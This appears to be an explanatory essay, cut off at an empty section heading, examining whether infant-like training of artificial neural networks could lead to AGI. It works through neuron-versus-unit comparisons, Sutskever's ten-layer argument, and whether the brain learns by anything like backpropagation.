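# Whether artificial neural networks trained the way infants learn could be the basis of artificial general intelligence

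## The argument and the terms it uses

An artificial neural network (ANN) is a computer program made of many simple connected units, loosely modeled on nerve cells. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, example after example, until the network performs its task well, so programmers do not write out by hand what the network should do. Deep learning means training networks with many layers of units, and it produced nearly all the leading AI systems of 2026.

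Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an AI system that can do, or learn to do, the range of intellectual tasks that people can. One argument that deep learning could lead there starts from infants. A newborn has a network of neurons and knows very little. It learns from what it sees, hears and does, and within some years it has the general intelligence that AGI would have to match. If artificial networks resemble the infant's brain closely enough, and their training resembles the infant's learning, then perhaps they can get to the same place. In steps, the argument goes:

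1. Artificial units replicate what matters in biological neurons.
2. Training recurrent networks (which process sequences, such as sentences) and convolutional networks (which mostly process images) resembles, at a high level, the way an infant learns.
3. Infants reach general intelligence by learning.
4. Systems that are alike in these respects can reach like results.

So deep learning could be the basis of AGI.

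The premises need different kinds of evidence. Neuroscientists can test the first, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has defended a version of it. Developmental psychologists can contribute the most on the second and third. The fourth is a rule for reasoning by analogy, and no experiment settles it directly, because two systems can be alike in many respects and still differ in the one that produces the result. The first premise also depends heavily on the meaning of "what matters", since a unit that leaves out most of a neuron's chemistry might or might not keep everything that intelligence requires.

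### From Turing's child machine to deep learning

The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote a report, *Intelligent Machinery*, using the human brain as his guiding analogy. He suggested that an infant's cortex is an "unorganized machine" that education organises, and discussed how to educate artificial machines of this sort with rewards and punishments. One type was a random network of very simple units. The philosophers Copeland and Proudfoot, who revived interest in this work, quote Turing's description of it as "about the simplest model of a nervous system".

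The better-known version is in Turing (1950), the paper that proposed judging a machine by whether an interrogator can tell it from a person in conversation. Turing would have been surprised if a machine needed more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to do well at this test. At Turing's own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, writing that much would take about sixty programmers fifty years, even if they threw nothing away. Turing wanted a quicker method and reasoned that an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience. The paper therefore suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. Turing hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

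Those few pages already contain several later disputes. Turing did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. On this view, some of the work of producing intelligence happens before the child machine learns anything. Turing left open how much, since the machine could be as simple as possible or have a complete system of logical inference built in. Its lessons would also differ somewhat from a child's, because it would have no legs and perhaps no eyes. Turing did not think this was a great obstacle, since Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education can succeed wherever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

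Connectionism, a movement in cognitive science that tries to explain intellectual abilities with neural networks, provided working models of the idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, networks that learned tasks from randomly chosen starting weights encouraged empiricists, who think that an infant's brain can construct intelligence from perception with a simple learning mechanism. The psychologist Jeffrey Elman and colleagues made the fullest case for this approach to development in their 1996 book *Rethinking Innateness*. Nativists answer that, for grammar at least, what children hear does not contain enough information to learn from without an inborn mechanism specific to the task. But nativists can also use connectionist models, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A network can start with a great deal of built-in structure, so objections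 to the third premise do not necessarily apply to deep learning.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik raised a different doubt in *An AI That Knows the World Like Children Do* (Scientific American, 2017). She placed neural networks in a "bottom-up" tradition, going back to David Hume and John Stuart Mill, that starts from raw data and extracts patterns. The rival "top-down" approach starts from abstract hypotheses and checks them against the data. Gopnik thinks young children somehow do both. They can learn from one or two examples, as top-down systems can, but they also form new concepts from what they see. If she is right, training a network resembles only the bottom-up half of how an infant learns.

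The argument's starting point appears in *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. They open with the idea that people owe their intelligence to large numbers of "relatively simple, non-linear neurons", which work in parallel and learn by strengthening or weakening their connections. This is close to the first and third premises combined, but weaker than either. Bengio and colleagues present it as the motivation for research on artificial networks, and do not claim that artificial units replicate neurons or that training resembles infancy. They stress that people seem to generalise well from far less experience than the networks of the time needed, and say that how humans learn so much from observation alone is a key question for AI.

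### Units, weights and layers

An artificial unit is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function:

y = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the constant (the "bias"), f is the nonlinear function and y is the output. A common choice for f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero.

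A unit might have two inputs, weights of 0.8 and −0.4, and a bias of −0.1. If the inputs are 1.0 and 0.5, the sum is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the unit outputs 0.5. If the inputs are 0.2 and 1.0, the sum is 0.16 − 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.34, and the unit outputs zero. The positive weight acts like an excitatory connection in the brain, and the negative weight like an inhibitory one.

A network arranges such units in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output layer holds the answer. The layers in between are called "hidden", and each takes the outputs of the layer below as its inputs. Without the bend in f, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. Bengio and colleagues attribute the success of deep networks to the way each layer combines the features below it into more abstract ones, as when edges make up a nose and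 a nose forms part of a face.

Everything the network learns is in its weights and biases, which usually start out random. The standard way to improve them is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the unit outputs 0.5 for the inputs 1.0 and 0.5 when the right answer is 1, and the error is the squared difference between output and answer, then the error is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. Calculus gives the slope of that error as −1.0 with respect to the first weight, −0.5 with respect to the second and −1.0 with respect to the bias. Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight or bias. The weights become 0.9 and −0.35, the bias becomes 0, the output rises to 0.725, and the error falls to about 0.076. Training repeats this over many examples. In a network with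 many layers, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error.

### Three architectures

The second premise concerns two ways of wiring units together. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same set of weights at every position of an image. A detector that looks at patches of three by three pixels needs only nine weights to find an edge anywhere in the image. A unit with a separate connection to every pixel of a 100-by-100 image would need 10,000 weights, and it would have to learn about each part of the image separately. CNNs made deep learning famous in 2012, when one trained on more than a million labelled photographs almost halved the error rate in ImageNet, a competition to recognise a thousand kinds of object.

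A recurrent neural network (RNN) feeds its own previous state back in as input, which gives it a simple memory and lets it process sequences. In a 1991 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elman trained a small RNN to predict the next word in sentences built from a 23-word vocabulary. The sentences could contain nested clauses, as in "Any man that chases dogs that chase cats … runs", where the verb has to agree with "man" despite the two plural nouns in between. After intensive training, the network predicted the grammatical continuations and no others, even in sentences that were not in its training data. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that the skill did not carry over to new words.

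Most leading AI models in 2026 are transformers, which relate all parts of an input to one another by learned attention and don't use recurrence or convolution as their main design. For each word in a passage (or each patch of an image), a transformer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the other words' keys, scales the match scores so that they add up to 1, and uses them as weights to average the other words' values. A word can therefore draw directly on any other word, however distant, whereas an RNN has to carry the information along step by step. So the second premise, read literally, is about an older generation of networks than today's best systems use. Its defenders need either to extend it to transformers or to explain why recurrence and convolution are the features that matter.

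### What the network learns from

A training recipe consists of an architecture and a learning signal, which is the information the training procedure uses to detect wrong outputs. In supervised learning, people attach the right answer to each example. In reinforcement learning, the network learns by trial and error to obtain more reward, such as points in a game. In self-supervised learning, the network predicts hidden or future parts of its input, such as the next word of a text, so nobody has to label the data.

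These signals carry very different amounts of information. Bengio and colleagues note that a label for one of N categories conveys at most log₂(N) bits on average, or about ten bits for a thousand categories, and that a reward conveys only a few. A stretch of video or sound contains far more. Turing wrote in 1950 that a pupil taught only through rewards and punishments receives no more information than the total number of them. He added that a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed". He proposed a second, "unemotional" channel through which the teacher could give instructions in language.

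Developers now use a different remedy. They begin with pretraining, a long general phase of self-supervised learning on a large body of data, and then use reinforcement learning to shape how the model uses what it has learned.

### Four ways to train a network like an infant

"Trained the way infants learn" can mean at least four things, and a network can match an infant in one of them but not the others.

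Training a network the way infants learn can mean giving it the same data. An infant gets a continuous stream of sights, sounds and touch from one body in a few familiar places, while a language model gets text, most of it written by and for adults. Researchers can narrow this gap by training a network on recordings from a camera worn on a child's head.

Training a network the way infants learn can mean using the same learning signals. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) distinguishes learning from observation, which it compares to self-supervised learning, from learning through action, which it compares to reinforcement learning. Infants do both. Between 6 and 12 months they get better at telling apart the sounds of their own language and worse at those of other languages, apparently by absorbing the statistics of what they hear. They learn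 to walk through trial and error, after a good deal of rolling and crawling. Children learn in both ways at once from birth, whereas engineers train language models in a fixed sequence, with a huge phase of prediction followed by a separate phase of reinforcement.

In a third sense, training a network the way infants learn means training it in the same order. Babies start out short-sighted, and their muscles tend to move in groups, so at first they have less to see and less to control. Dupoux and colleagues treat these limits as a kind of inborn curriculum that makes the problem simple at first and harder later.

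The last is the learner's own activity. Even newborns turn towards faces and voices, and older infants prefer to look at sequences that are neither too simple nor too complex for them, so infants select their own training data. A network trained on head-camera video benefits from the child's choices about where to look, which determined what the camera filmed, but it makes no such choices itself.

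The phrase "at a high level" in the second premise leaves unclear which of these senses is meant. If the claim is only that infants and networks both change their connections in response to experience, it is easy to defend, but such a loose similarity gives little reason to expect similar results. The analogy would be much stronger if the two matched in all four senses, but no leading AI system of 2026 matches infants in all four.

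### What counts as AGI, and how much the argument claims

AGI has no agreed definition. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but that AI still lacks essential faculties by others. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman suggested that same month that AGI was here, but neither specified a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) complained.

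OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it in psychological terms, as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper measures this on ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, which infants do all day. The scores are out of date, but they show that a system can be far ahead of most people in some abilities and lack another entirely.

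Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind defines AGI more plainly, as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises this definition for taking humans as the measure of generality and for leaving out physical tasks, and proposes judging systems by how fast they adapt to new tasks. The definition at the start of this section is close to Hassabis's but adds "or learn to do", because an infant can do hardly any intellectual tasks at first and counts as generally intelligent only because of what it can learn.

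The claim that such networks "could be the basis of AGI" has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, a suitable network given a child's experience would develop a mind as general as a person's. On the weak reading, deep learning of some kind could yield AGI, whether or not the training resembles childhood. The strong conclusion needs all four premises, while the weak one could be true even if the second premise were false.

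People hold these positions separately. Dupoux and colleagues think that current systems lack something essential because they stop learning once they are in use, and they want to build machines that learn more as children do. But they want to draw inspiration from natural intelligence without having to copy it, and they think fully autonomous learners of broad scope are probably decades away. Someone else might accept the weak conclusion and consider infants irrelevant, since the systems that now write software and solve research-level mathematics problems learned mostly from text that no infant could read.

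## Does an artificial unit replicate a biological neuron?

A neuron is a cell that takes in signals through a tree of fine branches, the dendrites, and sends out a signal along a fibre, the axon. The contact point between one neuron's axon and another's dendrite is a synapse, and a neuron in the cortex has thousands of them. When a signal arrives at a synapse, the sending cell releases a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell and shifts its voltage a little. Excitatory synapses push the voltage towards a threshold, and inhibitory synapses counteract them. The shifts spread through the dendrites to the cell body, where they add up and fade within tens of milliseconds. If the voltage near the start of the axon crosses the threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond. A neuron's spikes are all nearly the same size, so a stronger input can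 produce more spikes or earlier ones, but not bigger ones.

### From the neuron to the unit

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts reduced the biological neuron to a few rules. Their artificial neuron is either on or off at each tick of a clock shared by the whole network. It fires if enough of its excitatory inputs are on and none of its inhibitory inputs are. McCulloch and Pitts kept the many inputs, the two kinds of synapse, the threshold and the all-or-nothing output. They dropped the dendrites, the gradual fading of signals and nearly all the chemistry, and their neuron does not learn. Even so, networks of these neurons can compute any logical function of on-off inputs.

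Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron added learning to the artificial unit. Each connection had an adjustable weight, and a training rule changed the weights when the output was wrong. Later researchers replaced the sharp threshold with functions that have the usable slope gradient descent needs. Otherwise, the artificial unit of 2026 is still much like Rosenblatt's.

A modern artificial unit outputs a number such as 0.5, whereas a biological neuron either fires a spike or doesn't. Researchers usually interpret the number as a firing rate, so 0 represents a silent neuron and 0.5 represents one firing at half its maximum rate. But a receiving cell needs time to measure a rate. A neuron that fires 50 times a second fires about once every 20 milliseconds, so a cell that had to respond within that time would receive one spike or none. A group of neurons can convey the value faster. If 37 out of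 100 fire, the receiving cell gets the value 0.37 at once, but the artificial unit then represents a hundred neurons rather than one.

A firing rate also leaves out the timing of each spike. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, report that certain human neurons can follow inputs that fluctuate 400 to 600 times a second, compared with 100 to 200 in rats. This precision suggests that spike timing carries information that an average rate would lose.

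### Three meanings of "replicate"

Physical replication would mean a device that works by the same processes as a neuron, with membranes, channels and chemicals. Functional equivalence means only that the same inputs produce the same outputs, whatever the process, so a group of units can be equivalent to one neuron. Loose inspiration means that an engineer takes an idea from neuroscience without having to match the brain any further.

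The first premise requires artificial units to be functionally equivalent to biological neurons. Loose inspiration is not enough, because a system that borrowed one idea from the brain need not share any of the brain's abilities. Physical replication is unnecessary if intelligence depends on what neurons compute rather than what they are made of, as Turing believed. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) reports that in 1952 he said he was not interested in the fact that the brain has "the consistency of cold porridge".

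### Sutskever's ten-layer argument

Ilya Sutskever drew a bold conclusion from this kind of equivalence in a talk at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, a yearly meeting of AI researchers. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Artificial units and biological neurons are similar enough to compute the same things.
2. Neurons are slow, and fire only about ten times in a tenth of a second.
3. So whatever a person does in a tenth of a second takes about ten steps in sequence, however many neurons work side by side at each step.
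4. Each layer of an artificial network can carry out one such step.
5. So a large enough network with ten layers can do anything that a person can do in a tenth of a second.

Sutskever had worked from this idea for years. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* (2020), he recalled reasoning in about 2010 or 2011 that because people can recognise any object in 100 milliseconds, a big network with enough labelled data had to succeed at it too. He went on to be one of the three people behind the CNN that won ImageNet in 2012, so the idea has been a useful guide to research. But its first step was an assumption. Sutskever said he had thought an artificial neuron was probably not so different from a real one, and decided to "just assume it is and roll with it".

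If the steps hold, they show that a network with the right weights could do the task. They don't show that training would find those weights, or how much data it would take. The person in the example spent years learning to recognise objects, and the argument starts from the finished skill. It also puts no limit on how wide the ten layers would have to be.

The ten-layer argument covers only what a person can do in a tenth of a second. A minute of thought is 600 times as long and would take about 6,000 steps in sequence. Sutskever made a similar distinction in a passage of the talk that appears in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*. He linked the 0.1-second reaction to intuition, which deep learning had been copying, and described reasoning as less predictable. A network can take more steps by running repeatedly on its own output, as language models do when they write out their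 reasoning. Longer thought is therefore possible in principle, but the ten-layer argument gives no reason to expect that thousands of steps will add up to good reasoning.

### Exclusive-or in two layers or in one dendrite

The first step is the easiest to challenge, and exclusive-or (XOR) provides a small, exact test of it. XOR takes two inputs, each on (1) or off (0), and outputs 1 if exactly one is on and 0 otherwise. A single threshold unit cannot compute XOR, whatever its weights.

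Early perceptrons could compute AND, OR and NOT but not XOR, as the review *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* recounts. To compute XOR, a unit must fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose the unit fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ reaches a threshold θ. It must stay silent when both inputs are off, so θ must be greater than zero. It must fire when either input is on alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be at least θ. But then the weights sum to at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on, which XOR does not allow.

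Two layers of threshold units are enough to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Unit A has a weight of 1 for each input and a threshold of 1, so it fires if at least one input is on. Unit B has the same weights but a threshold of 2, so it fires only if both are on. The output unit has a weight of 1 for A and −1 for B, and fires when the weighted sum reaches 1.

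| x₁ | x₂ | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A single artificial unit cannot compute XOR because extra excitation can never turn it off. In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) recorded from the cell body and a dendrite of the same neuron in living human brain tissue outside the body. They discovered a new type of electrical pulse in the dendrite, which depends on calcium. The pulse was largest when the stimulus was just strong enough to trigger it, and it shrank as the stimulus grew. XOR requires this kind of response, which peaks at one active input and falls at two.

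The XOR result, though, came from a computer model that Gidon and colleagues built to match their recordings. In that model the dendrite computes XOR, while the cell body fires when one or more inputs are present, which is closer to OR. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, simulated human neurons and got an XOR-like response from the whole cell. Either of two groups of synapses could make the cell fire, but together they held the voltage so high that the cell stopped firing. Nobody yet knows how much a living brain uses this. Matthew Larkum, one of Gidon's co-authors, noted in a report by ECN Berlin that almost nothing is known about such dendrites in other species, or about how they operate when the whole brain is active.

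For the first premise, the finding is evidence against matching one unit to one neuron, but much weaker evidence against functional equivalence, since three simple units can do what the dendrite does. An engineer could also give a single unit a response that rises and then falls. *Single organic electrochemical neuron capable of anticoincidence detection* describes a hardware version that copies the neuron's response but not its biology, using one organic transistor to imitate the dendrite and a second circuit to act as the cell body.

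### How many units make a neuron

A real neuron has thousands of inputs, not just two as in XOR. To measure the gap between an artificial unit and a neuron at that scale, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex. The simulation included a realistic dendritic tree and a dozen types of ion channel. The researchers sent random spikes into the simulated cell's synapses, and the networks had to predict its voltage and output spikes from the same inputs, millisecond by millisecond.

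Beniaguev, Segev and London began with a much simpler simulated neuron, which only adds up its inputs, lets the total fade and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit imitated it almost perfectly. The pyramidal cell was far harder to imitate, and ordinary fully connected networks failed however wide or deep they were. The network that worked was a type of convolutional neural network that applies its weights along time instead of across an image, and it had seven layers of 128 units each. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it rated the correct one as more likely to contain the spike about 99% of the time. In the 2021 journal version, five to eight layers were enough, and Quanta Magazine put this at about 1,000 artificial units for one biological neuron.

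Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which sit at excitatory synapses and pass much more current when the voltage around them is already high. Synapses that are active close together can therefore amplify one another. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did as well as the seven-layer network had with the receptors present. A single hidden unit still failed, so other features of the cell also add to the difficulty.

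The figure of 1,000 units depends on the type of network used as well as on the neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound, since a smaller network might exist that their training did not find. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found a much smaller model. Their artificial neuron has an internal memory of several values that fade at different rates, and a small network combines these with the new inputs. One version matched the spikes of the same simulated cell with about 8,000 adjustable numbers, compared with around 10 million in the earlier network. An ordinary unit connected to all 1,278 of the cell's inputs would have 1,278 weights, so this version is only about six times as large as one ordinary unit.

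There is also reason to think the real gap is larger. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that the Jerusalem work compares one model with another, because nobody can record the full input-output function of a real neuron. Human neurons may also be more complex than rat neurons. In an experiment that Shapira and colleagues review, networks of every depth imitated a simulated human neuron less accurately than a rat neuron from the same layers of the cortex.

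### A difference in cost

A defender of the first premise can accept all this. If it takes 1,000 simple units, or one complicated unit, to match a neuron, then engineers can use more units or more complicated ones. The network needs more computation, but it's still the same kind of system.

If each of ten firings in a row is worth five to eight layers, the tenth of a second in Sutskever's argument corresponds to 50 to 80 layers instead of ten. Timothy Lillicrap of DeepMind, converting layers to neurons, suggested to Quanta Magazine that a 50-layer image classifier might be equivalent to ten real neurons. Engineers have trained networks of that depth for years. Sutskever's figure of ten layers depends on the doubtful assumption that a unit is equivalent to a neuron, but his general point that quick human abilities need only a moderate number of sequential steps does not.

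Idan Segev, one of Beniaguev's co-authors, wants AI developers to replace every simple unit with a small deep network. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called it an open question whether that would bring any advantage. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) have since tested the trade-off between the number of units and their complexity. They kept the total number of adjustable values fixed and varied how many units shared them. The networks were tested on adding two spoken digits and on predicting the next character in Wikipedia text. On both tasks, networks with a moderate number of moderately complex units did better than those with huge numbers of very simple units or a few very complex ones. With four times as many adjustable values, the best network for text went from 512 units with 15 internal memories each to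 1,024 units with 25 each.

Complex units can also make up for poorer wiring. In the ear and the auditory brain, neurons respond to particular ranges of frequency. In *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026) trained networks to recognise spoken digits, giving the artificial neurons either a band of neighbouring frequencies or a random selection. Neighbouring frequencies helped when the units were simple, but the advantage shrank as the units gained more internal memory and disappeared at the highest levels. On a second task, recognising gestures, the advantage of orderly wiring shrank but did not disappear.

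Both experiments fit the view that unit complexity is one resource among several. Simple units may be wasteful, but nothing in these results suggests that they can't work. The computation required can still limit what people can build. The cognitive scientist Jim Davies, writing in Nautilus, concluded from the Jerusalem work that simulating a brain at the biological level would take an enormous amount of computation.

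### Timing, chemistry and growth

In simulations by Li and colleagues, the XOR-like response appeared when input spikes arrived at scattered times and collapsed when all the synapses fired at once. A unit that receives one total per step cannot represent that difference, but a network can if each millisecond has its own set of inputs, as in the Jerusalem experiment, or if its units have memories that fade. Sutskever said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he doubted spikes were important, because researchers could get spiking networks to work only by making them simulate non-spiking ones. The Jerusalem experiment gives his view some support, since a network without spikes predicted a neuron's spikes to the millisecond. It remains unclear whether ordinary training would lead a network to use such timing.

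Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, are harder to judge. They can change how strongly whole populations of neurons respond and how readily their synapses change, sometimes for minutes or longer. The simulated rat neuron received only ordinary excitatory and inhibitory inputs, in runs of six seconds, so even a perfect imitation of it would not test the effects of neuromodulators. A programmer could easily add a signal that turns many units up or down together, but it is much less clear which chemicals to include. Spieler and colleagues (2023) mention voltage, calcium and other molecules as possible forms of memory inside a neuron, and say researchers are still debating which ones matter for computation.

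Neurons also grow new connections and lose old ones. In an artificial network, a missing connection is equivalent to a weight of zero, so training can in effect grow a connection by moving its weight away from zero, but only if the designer provided for that connection. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and connecting each one to every other would require about 2.6 × 10²⁰ weights. A network on that scale would have to add and remove connections as it learned, which standard training does not do.

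The most serious difficulty is that a network could match a piece of brain exactly at one moment and then diverge from it as both learned from the same experience. When 1,000 units model one neuron, only the weights in their first layer correspond to synapses. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that the deeper weights represent the cell's fixed behaviour, so in their account learning would change only the first layer, whereas gradient descent normally changes them all.

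### How much equivalence proves

Defending the first premise through groups of units also makes it less informative, because large networks can imitate a vast range of input-output functions, including those of systems unlike the brain. A network can predict how a petrol engine responds to the throttle without its units resembling pistons. Similarly, imitating a neuron shows that units can reproduce a neuron's behaviour when trained on it, but not that a network trained on photographs or text will come to work as a brain does. The analogy with infants therefore has to rest mostly on similarities in how networks and infants learn.

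Sutskever has become more cautious about the units. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that people's ability to learn so well proves it can be done. But he added that human neurons may "do more compute than we think", which could make things more difficult if that extra compute plays an important role. This possibility weakens the first step of the ten-layer argument, though a defender can still reply that replicating a neuron would only take more computation.

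The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng goes further, arguing that an artificial unit is nothing like a biological neuron, and that people understand so little about how neurons turn inputs into outputs that simulating the brain would be an extremely difficult route to AGI. Using groups of units can answer the objection that a single unit is too simple, but not the objection that neurons are poorly understood, because nobody can confirm that a network matches a function that nobody has fully measured. Ng still has some hope for AGI, based on how the brain learns. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the part of an animal's brain that normally processes sound, that tissue learned to see. Ng takes this as a hint that much of intelligence might come from one learning algorithm, or a few.

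## Does the brain learn by anything like gradient descent?

The claim that training a network resembles an infant's learning would be much stronger if the brain changed its synapses by something like gradient descent. Neuroscientists know a good deal about how single synapses change, but far less about what coordinates those changes across trillions of synapses so that behaviour improves. Coordinating them is called the credit assignment problem, and backpropagation solves it in artificial networks.

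### Backpropagation with two weights

A simple example is a network with one input, one hidden unit, one output unit and no biases. The input is 2, the weight w₁ from the input to the hidden unit is 0.5, and the weight w₂ from the hidden unit to the output is 0.4. In the forward pass, the hidden unit's activity is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the output is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If the right answer is 1, the squared error is 0.6² = 0.36.

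The backward pass starts at the output, where the slope of the error is 2 × (0.4 − 1) = −1.2. The output is w₂ times the hidden activity, so the slope for w₂ is −1.2 × 1 = −1.2. The slope for w₁ takes one more step, because w₁ affects the output only through the hidden unit. Changing the hidden activity changes the output by w₂ times as much, so the slope for the hidden activity is −1.2 × 0.4 = −0.48. Multiplying this by the input gives the slope for w₁, which is −0.48 × 2 = −0.96.

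With a step size of 0.1, w₂ rises to 0.52 and w₁ to 0.596, which brings the output to about 0.62 and reduces the error to 0.14. In a deeper network the same multiplication repeats layer by layer, so a single backward pass gives the slope for every weight. Finding the slopes by changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take millions of passes in a network with millions of weights.

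Engineers train an RNN by treating its time steps as layers, a method called backpropagation through time. Suppose one recurrent unit multiplies its previous state by a weight of 0.5 and adds the new input. If the inputs are 1, 0 and 0, its states are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If the last state should have been 1, the slope of the squared error with respect to that state is −1.5. At the third step the weight multiplied a state of 0.5, which contributes −1.5 × 0.5 = −0.75 to the slope for the weight. The slope with respect to the second state is −1.5 × 0.5 = −0.75, and at that step the weight multiplied a state of 1, which contributes another −0.75, for a total of −1.5. The calculation uses the old states, so the computer has to store them until the backward pass.

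### What changes a synapse

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection strengthens when one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire. In its simplest form, the change in weight is a small constant times the product of the two neurons' activities. Later experiments showed that many synapses strengthen if the sending neuron fires some milliseconds before the receiving one and weaken if it fires just after. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) classes both rules as local because they use only variables available at the synapse.

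Neither rule includes an error term. In the two-weight network, the units on both sides of w₂ are active, so Hebb's rule would increase w₂ whether the right answer was 1 or 0.

Dopamine provides something closer to an error signal. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. The neurons fired when juice came unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue came before the juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead, and their firing dipped if the juice didn't arrive. This pattern matches a reward-prediction error, which is roughly the reward received minus the reward expected. If a burst of dopamine strengthens recently active synapses, an animal can learn by trial and error, as infants partly do.

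But dopamine reaches many neurons at once. In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, MIT neuroscientist Mark Harnett calls this kind of learning inefficient because "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal". Each synapse's effect on the reward is hard to separate from the effects of all the others, and averaging those out takes more trials as the network grows. Backpropagation, by contrast, gives every hidden unit its own number, such as the −0.48 above.

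### The backward path and its weights

Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, made an early and influential case against backpropagation in the brain. Crick (1989), in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, objected that it would require information to travel rapidly backwards along axons, which carry signals in one direction. The brain could use separate fibres for the return signal, but the backward synapses would then need the same strengths as the forward ones. The hidden unit's share of −0.48 is correct only because the backward pass used w₂ itself. In a brain, the two synapses would be on different cells, and nothing obvious would keep their strengths equal while one of them learned.

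Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that the backward weights need not match the forward ones. In their method, feedback alignment, the error travels back through fixed random weights. If the backward weight in the example is 0.7 instead of 0.4, the hidden unit's share becomes −0.84 and w₁ rises to 0.668 instead of 0.596, so the step is too large but still in the right direction. A negative backward weight would at first push w₁ the wrong way. But in a network with many hidden units, the random feedback influences the hidden activity, which in turn affects how the next layer's weights change, so the forward weights gradually align with the backward ones.

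Feedback alignment, which sends errors backward through fixed random weights, works well in small networks and much less well in large ones. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a variant that sends the output error straight to each part of the network through such weights. On ImageNet, a 32-layer CNN trained this way classified 44.2% of images correctly, compared with 69.2% with backpropagation. A small transformer learned almost nothing, scoring 0.7%. Lin and colleagues then replaced the fixed weights with small networks that learn to imitate the layers above. Accuracy rose to 61.3% for the CNN and 66.3% for the transformer, which reached 73.6% with backpropagation.

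Those ImageNet networks still used ordinary gradients inside each of three large blocks. Lin and colleagues also tried sending separate feedback to every layer on CIFAR-10, a much easier set of small photographs in ten classes. The improved method reached 81.5% accuracy, against 92.2% for backpropagation. So networks can learn by feedback alignment without matched weights, but the mismatch lowers their accuracy considerably.

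Matched weights may also be less far-fetched than Crick thought. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) point out that in some models the forward and backward synapses between two neurons always change by the same amount. If both also decay slowly, any initial difference between them fades. For example, if one starts at 0.4 and the other at 0.9, and both lose 1% of their strength at each step, the gap shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.025 after 300 steps, however much learning changes their strengths in the meantime.

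### Keeping errors apart from signals

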